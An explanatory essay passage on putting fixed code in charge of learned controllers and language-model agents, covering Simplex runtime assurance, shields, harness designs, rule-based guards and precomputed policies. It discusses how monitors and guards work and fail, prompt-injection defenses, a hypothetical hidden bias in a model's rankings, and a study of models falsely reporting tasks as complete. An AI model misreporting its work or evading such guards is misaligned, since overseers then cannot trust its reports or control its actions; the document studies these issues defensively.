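That small program left the decision to people on the ground, but the Simplex architecture automates it. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, with no limit on how much it optimizes. A simple decision module monitors it and switches to a simple, verified backup controller when necessary. In ATLANTIS, the fixed part calls the search when it needs a result, whereas in Simplex the optimizer runs by default and the fixed part interrupts it.

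Lui Sha, who developed Simplex, calls the idea "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008) illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They restrict the fast program to rearranging the list, so that it can't add, delete or change items, and check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

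A vehicle's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks whether the backup could still rescue the vehicle afterwards. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call a state recoverable if the backup could take over there and keep the system safe from then on, with no time limit. The module checks the system at regular intervals of length Δt. With the system in state *x* and the complex controller proposing command *u*, it leaves that controller in charge only if both of these hold:

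- No state that the system could pass through during the next Δt is unsafe.
- Every state that it could be in at the end of Δt is recoverable.

The system stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup is certain to succeed. Each command that passes the test keeps the system safe until the next check and leaves it recoverable. The first command that fails the test never runs, and the backup takes over while the system is still recoverable.

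Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use a one-dimensional example that amounts to a car approaching a wall. The backup brakes at 1 m/s², and the module checks every 0.1 seconds. A car moving at speed *v* needs *v*²/2 meters to stop at that rate, so at distance *d* from the wall it is recoverable if

*v*² ≤ 2*d*

Say the car is 10 meters away at 4 m/s, and the complex controller keeps asking to accelerate at 1 m/s². The module works out where each request would lead:

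| After | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | *v*² | 2*d* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.1 | 9.595 | 16.81 | 19.19 | Allow |
| 0.2 s | 4.2 | 9.18 | 17.64 | 18.36 | Allow |
| 0.3 s | 4.3 | 8.755 | 18.49 | 17.51 | Brake instead |

If the backup takes over at 0.2 seconds and keeps braking, the car stops 0.36 meters from the wall. After one more step of acceleration, the car would still be almost 9 meters away, but it would hit the wall at about 1 m/s even if it then braked. This is why the module tests for recoverability instead of waiting until the car is close to the wall.

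The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 0.8 m/s², the same switch comes too late, and the car hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. Engineers can allow for this by assuming weaker brakes, but then the module interrupts earlier on dry roads too. Yang and colleagues needed a similar margin for a car approaching a stop sign. Their method could certify the backup only if the car treated the sign as 1.3 distance units closer than it was.

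The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the test allows, the car in the example brakes to 1.7 m/s, accelerates for a tenth of a second and then brakes again. Such rapid switching can wear out machinery and annoy passengers. Designers can keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, or use a filter that picks the safe command closest to the one requested. A filter applying the same test would begin by braking at only about 0.14 m/s². But finding the closest safe command is an optimization, so the guard now contains a search. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that this search may fail or finish late for some vehicles, so they prefer Simplex. On their wheeled robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average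 and 4.13 at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

In the best-known success of this kind, the complex controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system has only this one recovery maneuver and uses it when the maneuver's predicted path comes too close to the terrain. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably be enough to make them do so.

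An AI controller should not control that switch. Sha's method requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part. That is easier to ensure for a program that outputs only steering angles than for one that can edit files on the computer where the decision module runs.

### Shielding a system that learns

A reinforcement learner may try dangerous actions. A shield applies the Simplex idea by checking each action the learner proposes and substituting a safe one if necessary. Hobbs and colleagues use the term for protection during training, but the same check can stay in place afterwards. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, adapt Simplex to neural controllers, including ones trained by reinforcement learning. Their version also retrains the network after the backup steps in, so that it should need the backup less often.

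A learner may come to depend on its shield. If it is rewarded only for speed and the shield always brakes before a wall, nothing in the reward trains it to brake. The combination is safe, but the learned controller would crash without the shield. Penalizing the learner whenever the shield intervenes encourages it to stay away from the safety boundary.

Jäger and colleagues tested a learned controller trained to imitate another driver of the robot, with a standard path-following program as the backup. They report that the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, where "safe" means only that the robot stayed within set limits on its heading and its distance from the path.

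### Rules against learning in simulated driving

Besides adding safety, fixed rules can outperform learned planners. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) started from an old formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. The paper tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark that replays recorded city traffic in simulation and scores planners from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, making progress and driving comfortably. In traffic that reacted to the car, the formula alone scored about 77, higher than the learned planners it was tested against.

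They then added a very narrow search. Their planner combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each of the 15 resulting options for a few seconds, scores them by written criteria and takes the best. The planner itself scored about 92. A version with a learned component won that year's nuPlan competition, but the learned part adjusted only the later portion of the planned path and had almost no effect on the driving score. The winning design was "rule-based" in that people wrote its options and scoring criteria, but it still ran an optimizer at every step.

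Learned planners have since caught up, though adding a rule-based step can still raise their scores by a few points. In 2025 *CaRL*, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 90.6 in reactive traffic and 91.3 in traffic replayed from a recording. Another learned planner, Diffusion Planner, scored about 90 in replayed traffic and about 94 when a rule-based step refined its output, compared with about 93 for the 2023 planner. Simulated scores are weak evidence about real roads, where fixed rules have also caused incidents.

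### Robots with a language model on top

Many robot developers now use neural networks for both planning and movement. In Helix, a system that the humanoid robot maker Figure described in 2025, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a summary to a much smaller network, which sets the robot's movements 200 times a second. The split follows Gat's reasoning about speed, but both parts are learned.

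In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), one model breaks a request into steps, can look things up online and checks whether each step has succeeded. It sends instructions in ordinary language to a second model, which turns them into movement. In the kitchen example, the first model would decide whether to wait at the closed door, try the other one or give up, which was the sequencer's job. This makes the system a model-driven agent with no fixed controller at that level. π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, goes further by using a single network that first outputs the next subtask and then the motion for it.

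The parts that remain fixed are mostly at the lowest level of control. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its robot models can work with separate low-level controllers, specific to each robot, which avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep the robot stable. Such limits can stop an arm from crushing someone's hand, but they would not stop it from gently pouring bleach into a drinking glass, because every movement involved is within the limits.

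Catching that sort of error requires checking the instruction as well as the movement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds such a check for vehicles. According to the paper, existing Simplex-style designs mainly check for collisions and for leaving the road. The framework also tests each high-level command, which passes only if the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. This is again a test of recoverability, but someone first has to list what counts as a failed mission, and that list is much longer for a household robot than for a delivery route.

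## How is fixed code put in charge of a language model?

A language model's reply has no effect until a program uses it. The program around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and main loop, is called the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness and lists control of the loop as one of the harness's six jobs. Developers differ in how much of that control they give the model.

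Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) makes the usual distinction between workflows and model-driven agents, which Anthropic just calls agents. In a workflow, prewritten code sets the order of the steps and the model fills in the content of some of them. In a model-driven agent, the model chooses each step and normally decides when the task is finished.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives a formal description that fits both. The harness is in some state s. It sends the model a prompt p(s), receives a reply c, and moves to a new state:

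s′ = h(s, c)

Both p and h are deterministic code, so even an agent whose every move comes from the model runs on fixed code in this sense. Designs differ in how much h lets c determine. If h stores the reply and always goes on to the next stage, the reply doesn't affect the order of the stages. If h uses the reply to choose among three branches, the model determines only which branch runs. If h carries out whatever command the reply contains, the model is the controller.

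### From a pipeline to a guarded agent

A pipeline gives the model the least control. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model writes an outline, a check confirms that it meets set criteria, and a model then writes the document. A programmer can add branches, for example by having a model sort customer messages into categories, each with its own pipeline. The model then influences the path only by choosing among the categories the programmer listed.

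A state machine also allows repetition. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that builds engineering simulations one step at a time. Each step starts in a generation state and moves to verification. If a check fails, the agent goes to a refinement state and then back to verification, and it can also pause to ask an engineer. The model reasons and calls tools freely within a state, but it can move between states only along transitions the programmer defined. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that existing designs of this kind fix their states before the run and cannot add one when the evidence fits none of them.

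The model can also write the whole plan at the start, as a list of tool calls that code then carries out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends this as a defense against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Suppose the plan is to read today's calendar and email a summary to a manager. A planted calendar entry cannot add a call that forwards private files, because the model wrote the plan before it saw the calendar. It can still change what the email says, since the plan fixes the calls and not their inputs. (CaMeL, a security system built on a similar idea, also tracks where the inputs came from.)

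When nobody can list the steps beforehand, the programmer can let the model run its own loop between two fixed points. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of exploring a program for security flaws. The model decides what to look at next, while code sets the maximum number of steps and the checks that end the search.

Finally, the model can run the entire task while a guard checks each tool call before it takes effect.

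| Design | Who chooses the next step | Who decides to stop | What the model can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Code | Code, after the last stage | The content of each stage, and the branch if there is one |
| State machine | Code, using check results and the model's requests | Code, on reaching an end state | Content, and how often a loop repeats |
| Plan run without changes | The model, once, before the first action | Code, at the end of the plan | The whole sequence at the start, and only content after that |
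| Bounded sub-agent | The model, between two checkpoints | Code, through a step limit and other checks | Anything its tools allow before the next checkpoint |
| Guarded agent | The model | The model, unless the guard refuses | Any call that the guard lets through |

Even when a plan runs without changes, a model chose the order of its steps during the run, so the plan is not a fixed controller. It is easy to mistake for one because nothing can alter that order once the plan starts. Qi and colleagues object that code will carry out a wrong or incomplete plan just as it would a good one.

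### Eight pages and a written loop

Qi and colleagues argue that code should control every part of a task whose structure is known. Their example is to fetch eight web pages, summarize each and write a report. A program needs only a few lines for this:

```
for page in pages:
    summaries.append(summarize(fetch(page)))
write_report(summaries)
```

The program calls the model eight times for summaries and once for the report. Its loop reaches each page exactly once, whatever the model returned for earlier pages. If the model runs the task instead, it must decide at every turn whether to fetch another page, summarize one or start the report. It may fetch page 1 twice, leave out page 5, or write the report after six pages.

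*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) makes a similar argument about listing every relevant item in a document. A model that lists items in one pass has no fixed order to check against, so it misses some and repeats others, even with unlimited room to write. The paper's solution is also a controller that goes through the possibilities systematically and calls the model for each.

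Running the loop in code also changes what goes into the model's prompt. A model-driven agent usually needs the task history in every prompt because the model has to infer its progress from it. Qi and colleagues build each prompt from the chain of function calls that led to it, plus short summaries of finished calls. The prompt therefore grows with how deeply the calls are nested, not with the number of steps taken.

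The loop guarantees eight calls to *summarize*, but a summary can still be wrong. These three lines also have no rule for loading failures. If page 5 fails to load, the program will crash or give the model an error message to summarize, whereas a model in charge might look for an archived copy.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose a model makes the right control decision with probability *p* each time, independently, and never repairs a mistake. It then makes *t* decisions in a row correctly with probability *p*ᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level *s*:

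H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

The eight-page task takes about 17 control decisions if the model chooses each fetch, each summary and the report.

| Accuracy per decision | All 17 correct | All 100 correct | Decisions before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the fault is "structural". A stronger model errs less often, but its accuracy stays below 100%, so it will probably make a mistake on a long enough task. They are right if the guarantee has to be absolute. How much this matters in practice depends on how good the model is and on the two assumptions behind the formula, which Sinha and colleagues state and then test.

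If a model's errors are not independent, long runs can be more or less reliable than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of decisions in nine runs out of ten, and on 9.1% in the tenth, perhaps because that task confuses it. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but about 81% of its 100-decision runs are free of errors, compared with 37% if the mistakes were spread evenly. But one mistake can also lead to more. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. When they planted wrong totals in the conversation, models that answered directly made more mistakes later. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

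The error rate can also be very low. In a version of the test with all the words given at once, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, that is one error in roughly 10,000 steps, so 100 steps would all be correct 99% of the time. The result shows that per-step accuracy is not inherently limited to 99%, but it is little direct evidence about control decisions, because looking up and adding numbers is easier than deciding what an agent should do next.

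The assumption that mistakes are final is the weaker of the two. A model that fetches page 1 twice has wasted a call but can carry on. If an agent errs on 1% of decisions but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the success rate to use in the formula is 99.9%. Repair doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as payments.

Instead of using a written loop, the harness can let the model choose the order in which it summarizes pages and reject any report until every page on the list has a summary. The model may still waste calls or run out of time before it produces an acceptable report.

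If the programmer already knows the steps, asking a model to choose them adds a source of error and gains nothing. This is the more modest argument that remains, and I think it is hard to dispute. Qi and colleagues come close to it themselves. They accept that open-ended research or brainstorming may suit a model-driven agent, and their own programs sometimes ask the model "which stage next?" and branch on the answer, so the model can affect the path within the branches provided. They also describe a program that has the model rewrite a failing function and keeps the new version if it passes the tests, which means the controller is no longer fixed.

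One agent that operates a computer through its screen, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps, completed 86.8% of the tasks in three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps, and the best system scored 80.4%. The gap cannot be attributed only to whether fixed code ran the loop, because the agents also differed in other ways.

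### Who decides that the work is done

Many agent frameworks end a run when the model signals that it is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which a customer's internet speed had to be at least 200 megabits per second. The speed measured only 27.5, but the model declared the task complete and the harness stopped.

To see how common such errors are, they had models end each message to a simulated telecom customer with a tag for the stage of the task, and compared the tags with the actual state of the system. GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 were correct about 90% of the time or more before acting and nearly as often after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was correct every time in mid-task, if a formatting fault is disregarded, but only 48.1% of the time once the work was complete. All its errors at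 that point were cautious, naming a stage it had already passed. Such errors waste effort, but that is usually better than stopping with the customer's connection still broken.

Circumstances can also change whether a model reports a task as finished. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. They recommend checking the model's report against the state of the task wherever the harness can read that state, but someone has to write that check for each kind of task.

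Models can also fail to stop. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the analysis of DNA sequencing data, the model sometimes repeats a tool call when it should finish. Code detects the repetition and prompts the model to write its summary. In the recorded runs, this happened 14 times. The prompt ended the loop 12 times, and a cap on the number of calls ended the other two. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) blocks a call that has appeared three times with the same inputs, and reminds the model of unfinished items before accepting that the work is complete. The model still decides whether to stop after a reminder, so only the cap guarantees an end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) adds that a cap works only if it covers the whole path by which results return to the model. For instance, a limit on one tool does not stop two agents that keep passing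 a task back and forth.

### A guard made from a company manual

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further than caps and reminders by turning a written procedure into a guard. Its example is a manual for business trips. Employees must check the distance before booking, must not fly distances under 500 kilometers, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

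Language models translate the manual once, before any run. One model writes the rules in formal logic, a second invents example runs and marks each as allowed or forbidden, and a program reports where the two disagree. A third model settles disputes. Simplified, the result for one route looks like this:

- ¬(train ∨ flight) **W** checked: no booking until someone has checked the distance.
- **G**(short → **G** ¬flight): once the distance turns out to be short, no flight from then on.
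- **F**(train confirmed ∨ flight confirmed): a booking must succeed before the run ends.
- class = business → business allowed: a condition on the details of a single call.

The guard needs the rule marked **F** because an agent that did nothing would satisfy all the others. Conditions on details can also be arithmetic, such as a price limit.

A program then treats the rules as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the outside world determines their results. For every position, it works out which calls bring the task closer to completion and which are unsafe, meaning they break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable. This resembles the recoverability test in Simplex, except that the guard looks up most answers in a precomputed solution.

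Suppose an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

1. The agent tries to book a train. The guard blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance.
2. The agent tries to book a flight, and the guard blocks that for the same reason.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 kilometers. A language model called the labeler reads this result and files it under "500 km or more". The guard reminds the agent that it still has to make a booking.
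4. The agent tries to book business class. A flight is now permissible but this class is not, so a solver searches for details that satisfy the rules, and the guard suggests the same flight in economy.
5. The agent books economy. Once the airline confirms, the guard will let it finish.

While a model is writing a call, MENTOR can also rule out words that could lead only to a forbidden tool, if the model's inner workings are accessible.

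The main test was MANTRA, a benchmark by the same researchers. Each figure below is the share of tasks on which all five attempts followed the procedure and succeeded.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With guard | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

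Each domain has only 43 to 57 tasks and the standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The overall pattern is still convincing. On another group's benchmark, the guard raised the score of Qwen3, a small open model, from 37% to 80% on banking tasks.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the advice. On a business-class request like this one, a rival guard called AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. Another guard, DynaGuard, which uses a language model as its judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one run, including harmless lookups, because of a confirmation rule that didn't apply.

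MENTOR's verdicts are deterministic, but they depend on labels and rules that language models produced. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, Qwen3 passed all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labeling. When any of five open models did the labeling without special training, Qwen3 scored 7% or less, far below its score with no guard. Results also depend on which model translates the manual into rules. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, and on one domain Qwen3's score fell from 64% to 34% when a Claude Sonnet model wrote the rules instead. They note that agreement with the example runs doesn't prove that the rules capture the manual.

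On MANTRA, after 25 calls the guard lets the agent finish even if the booking is still missing. The guard also checks only tool calls, so an agent could tell a customer something false without triggering any rule.

### A complete pipeline for customs codes

Every traded product needs a customs code, which determines the duty on it. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a pipeline that assigns these codes in six stages. The order never changes. For a plastic film that protects phone screens, it works like this:

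1. A model extracts the material, form and use from the seller's description and sets aside marketing terms.
2. Keyword and similarity searches retrieve about forty possible headings, from plastics to phone parts.
3. A model reads the headings and keeps about ten. They include 39.19 (self-adhesive plastic film), 39.20 (other plastic film) and 39.26 (other plastic articles).
4. The program loads the official notes for those headings. A model ranks the candidates again, keeps three and puts 39.19 first, because a specific heading takes priority over a general one.
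5. A model chooses the subheading 3919.90, since the film does not come in narrow rolls.
6. A model returns the top three codes, with arguments for and against and quotations from the rules.

This is a search for the best code, divided among several narrow components. None of them can add a stage, return to an earlier one, or send the result anywhere.

On 632 products, the pipeline's first choice had the right four-digit heading 75.0% of the time and the right six-digit code 64.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues traced where it lost the correct heading in each of the 158 four-digit errors:

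| What happened to the correct heading | Errors |
|---|---|
| The search in stage 2 missed it | 35 |
| Stage 3 dropped it | 3 |
| Stage 4 dropped it | 16 |
| Stage 4 kept it but ranked another heading first | 102 |
| Stage 6 overruled it | 2 |

So in about two thirds of the errors, the model's input included the right answer and the relevant notes, but the model chose a different answer. The 35 search failures result more directly from the fixed order, because the pipeline cannot return to stage 2. An agent that could search again might have corrected some of them.

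Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. An expert reviewed 226 six-digit disagreements and found that the rules supported the pipeline's answer in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34. Most of the rest were open to argument. Counting those 96 answers as correct would raise six-digit accuracy to about 79%. The benchmark also classifies a self-adhesive screen film under 3926.90, so the answer in the example would be marked wrong.

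One mistake by Zhang and colleagues' pipeline shows that its code could ensure the model received a rule but couldn't make the model apply it. Plastic filament for 3D printers belongs under a heading for its form. Zhang and colleagues use it to explain why a model needs the official notes, since without them it tends to classify by material. Their pipeline loads those notes in stage 4, but it still classified the filament by material.

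### Inside a single step

This kind of stage limits what goes into the model and what comes out. In between, the network can compute anything it is capable of, including learned search with an objective that nobody wrote. Requiring a particular output format doesn't change this. Qi and colleagues say that such requirements guarantee the form of a decision but not its correctness.

If the model in stage 4 slightly favored headings with low import duties, importers would pay too little on thousands of borderline products. Every stage would still run in order, every answer would be a real code, and the quoted rules would be genuine. A guard could catch the bias only if it had an independent way to judge the ranking, and with that, the pipeline would hardly need a model at that stage.

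As with the shop's solver, the output format still limits the harm. A model that picks one of ten headings conveys at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). Free text can carry far more, including instructions that influence the next model to read it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a way to find invoices in a folder in which a separate model call reads each file and returns only yes or no. A file with planted instructions can falsify the answer about itself but can't affect the answers about other files. If each call returned a written summary instead, a planted sentence could reach the model that combines the summaries, even though the code would run the same steps.

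## Can the optimizing be done in advance and only its result deployed?

The customs pipeline calls a language model at most of its stages, and nobody can see what the model computes there. For recurring decisions, a builder can instead run the optimizer before deploying the agent and install only its answer, as a table or a program. The shop owner did this by replacing the solver with the line "buy 60 from A and the rest from B". That line came from optimization but does none itself. People can read and test it before it places an order. But it stays the same when circumstances change, so the shop overpaid after B cut its price.

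### Collision advice from a table

Airliners carry a system that detects other aircraft and advises the pilots to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. The present system, TCAS, follows a large set of if-then rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of needless alerts in ways that are hard to predict. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers specified what they wanted to avoid, and a computer worked out in advance the best advice for every situation.

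In the version for airliners, a situation consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advice, and the time until the two are too close horizontally. Engineers attached a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing advice. Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of a problem, then fills in the table using Bellman's equation:

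V(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

V(s) is the lowest expected total penalty from situation s onward. c(s, a) is the penalty for giving advice a now, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The values at the moment the aircraft meet are known, so the computer can work backward from them one step at a time. In flight, the system still compares the stored values of the maneuvers to pick the best, but it doesn't need to look ahead because the computer did that in advance.

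Engineers can plot such a table and inspect its advice. A plot of a simplified version has a region where the table gives no advice although a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it and advice carries a penalty. Anyone who thinks pilots should get advice anyway can object before an aircraft flies with the table. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating simulation and adjustment, and a nine-month trial in ordinary flights still showed that more changes were needed.

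A table computed in advance has to cover every situation, whereas a program that searches in flight only has to handle the current one. Five quantities with ten values each give 100,000 situations, and two more quantities would raise that to 10 million. ACAS X keeps its table manageable by condensing all the horizontal motion into a single number.

### Solving a help desk's decisions once

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, apply the same method to agents built on language models. They observe that an agent doing routine work words its messages differently each time but keeps facing the same few choices. Their "Bellman language model" computes those choices beforehand:

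1. Simple text-matching rules turn past conversations into a series of states. A state keeps only the facts that matter for the next move, such as the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, and which checks remain.
2. Counting past cases gives the probability of each outcome and the cost of each move.
3. A standard algorithm finds the policy with the lowest expected cost.
4. A controller carries out the policy. If the state determines what to send, the controller sends it without calling the model. Otherwise, and in any state it has not seen before, the model writes the turn. The controller then updates the state and takes over again when it can.

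Their main example is a customer who can't send picture messages. Three things may be wrong, alone or together, and the agent has one check for each, which also fixes the fault if it is there. Eight past cases give these figures:

| Check | Cases with the fault | Probability | Customer turns | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad with roaming switched off | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
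| Airplane mode on | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Phone limited to the old 2G network | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The policy makes the check with the highest probability per turn first. Suppose the customer has only one fault, and two neighboring checks, i and j, have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ of finding it and take cᵢ and cⱼ turns. Putting i first makes a customer with fault j wait cᵢ turns longer, which adds pⱼcᵢ turns on average. Putting j first adds pᵢcⱼ. So i should go first if pᵢ/cᵢ is larger than pⱼ/cⱼ. When customers can have several faults, the rule is only an approximation, but with three checks it is easy to try all six orders.

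When the travel question comes first, followed by airplane mode and then the network setting, the four customers with the network fault need all the checks and take 4 turns each. Three customers have only the roaming fault and finish after 1 turn, and the last customer finishes after 2. The total is 21 turns, compared with 22 to 30 for the other five orders. Asking about travel last gives the worst result because the six customers with the roaming fault then take all 4 turns.

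When a new customer has all three faults, the controller sends the checks in this order. At one point the customer asks where to find a setting. The controller has no rule that can interpret the question, so the model writes the reply, the only one of the agent's five that it writes, and the controller then carries on.

The full telecom controller has 14 checks. It also follows the company's troubleshooting guide, which puts two other checks ahead of the travel question.

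The approach depends on new states eventually ceasing to appear. In 1,721 training conversations, Vatsa and Eiers found 69 states, and the last 179 conversations added none. If a share *p* of conversations led to a new state, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With *n* = 179, this means with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.7% of similar conversations would reach a new state. In the tests, 2 of 965 did. The builder can use this method to estimate one part of the controller's coverage, but the estimate holds only while customers keep bringing the same mix of problems.

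### What the precomputed policy gained

Vatsa and Eiers tested the method on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The final controller gave these results on 114 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 33 (29%) | 20.9 |
| Qwen with the controller | 109 (96%) | 1.5 |
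| Opus alone | 110 (96%) | 16.9 |
| Opus with the controller | 112 (98%) | 0.25 |

The cost of a conversation fell from $0.49 to about one cent for Opus. In an earlier round with different tasks, the controller solved 79% of them without a model. It asked the customer to describe what was on the phone's screen whenever it had nothing prepared.

The optimizing explains little of this. In that earlier round, Qwen with the controller solved 102 of 114 tasks using the computed order, 103 using the order in the troubleshooting guide and 97 using a random order. On its own, Qwen failed mostly because it passed the customer to a human before trying every check. A controller that works through all the checks, in almost any order, prevents this, so the telecom result is better evidence for fixed controllers than for precomputed policies. Putting the computed checklist in Qwen's prompt helped less,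 raising its score from 31 tasks to 69, and the model still had to write every turn.

Ordering stock is a better test of the optimizing itself. On the inventory benchmark described earlier, where the best mix of formula and language model scored 0.538, Vatsa and Eiers reached 0.625 with no language model. That version still optimized while in use, because it simulated possible futures before each order. A version that instead applied a formula to its current estimates of demand and delivery times scored 0.611, so looking ahead during use helped slightly. In telecom, looking ahead gave no consistent benefit. A version that planned two moves ahead solved 93 tasks in the earlier round, fewer than the fixed order, and 111 in the final round, slightly more.

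The method did little for fixing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, because most of that work is writing code. The state determined only 15 to 22% of the agent's turns, a share that a builder can measure beforehand by replaying old logs. The best version succeeded in 19 of 63 runs, compared with 14 for the agent alone, but the difference could be due to chance. A one-line rule to stop at the first passing test also succeeded in 19 runs. On two retail benchmarks, where the agent alone already solved most tasks, the controllers did not improve results.

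Language models played all the telecom customers, and real customers may be harder to interpret. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the people, and gave more information at the start. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

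This matters more for a controller that reads replies by matching text than for a model that reads them itself. If the rules can't read a reply, the only loss is a model call, but if they misread it, the customer may get the wrong instruction. A 9-point effect is too small to explain Qwen's 67-point gain, and Qwen also improved from 45 to 63 of 64 tasks when Opus played the customer. The saving in model calls is less certain to carry over.

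### Programs that a model writes once

A model can also write the agent's program before deployment. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model works from a written specification of a task and fills in short functions inside tested templates. Each program must pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known correct answers. If it fails, the model tries again with the error message. The search satisfices, accepting the first program that passes.

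On 400 tasks that required choosing a function and filling in its inputs, 96% of the programs passed, and they made no model calls when they ran. The other 4% failed when checked against known answers, so the builder would discover the failures before deployment. Writing a program used 9,600 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 552 each time a model handled the request directly, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 uses.

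Messier inputs still need a model. On 5,680 scanned invoices, a program that used only text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. When the program called a model for each extraction, it got 80.0%, the same result as using a model directly.

Trooskens and colleagues also describe a program that decides whether an insurer will pay for a weight-loss and diabetes drug. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in a form, and written code makes the decision. The code approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body mass index of at least 30 and has already tried other treatment without success. An implausible blood-sugar value goes to a person. An auditor can read the whole rule, but if the model enters a plausible wrong diagnosis, the code will apply the rule without flagging an error.

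### Workflows taken from past runs

If nobody has written a specification, a workflow can be built from past runs. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had a model turn records of successful runs into a fixed workflow for each of three phone tasks, such as moving an alarm. The workflows call a model only to choose from a list of options or to write text, and that text can never determine which step comes next. On 30 new cases, the workflows solved all 30 and the original agent solved 29, and a typical workflow run cost 98 times less. The savings covered the cost of creating each workflow after 31 to 50 runs.

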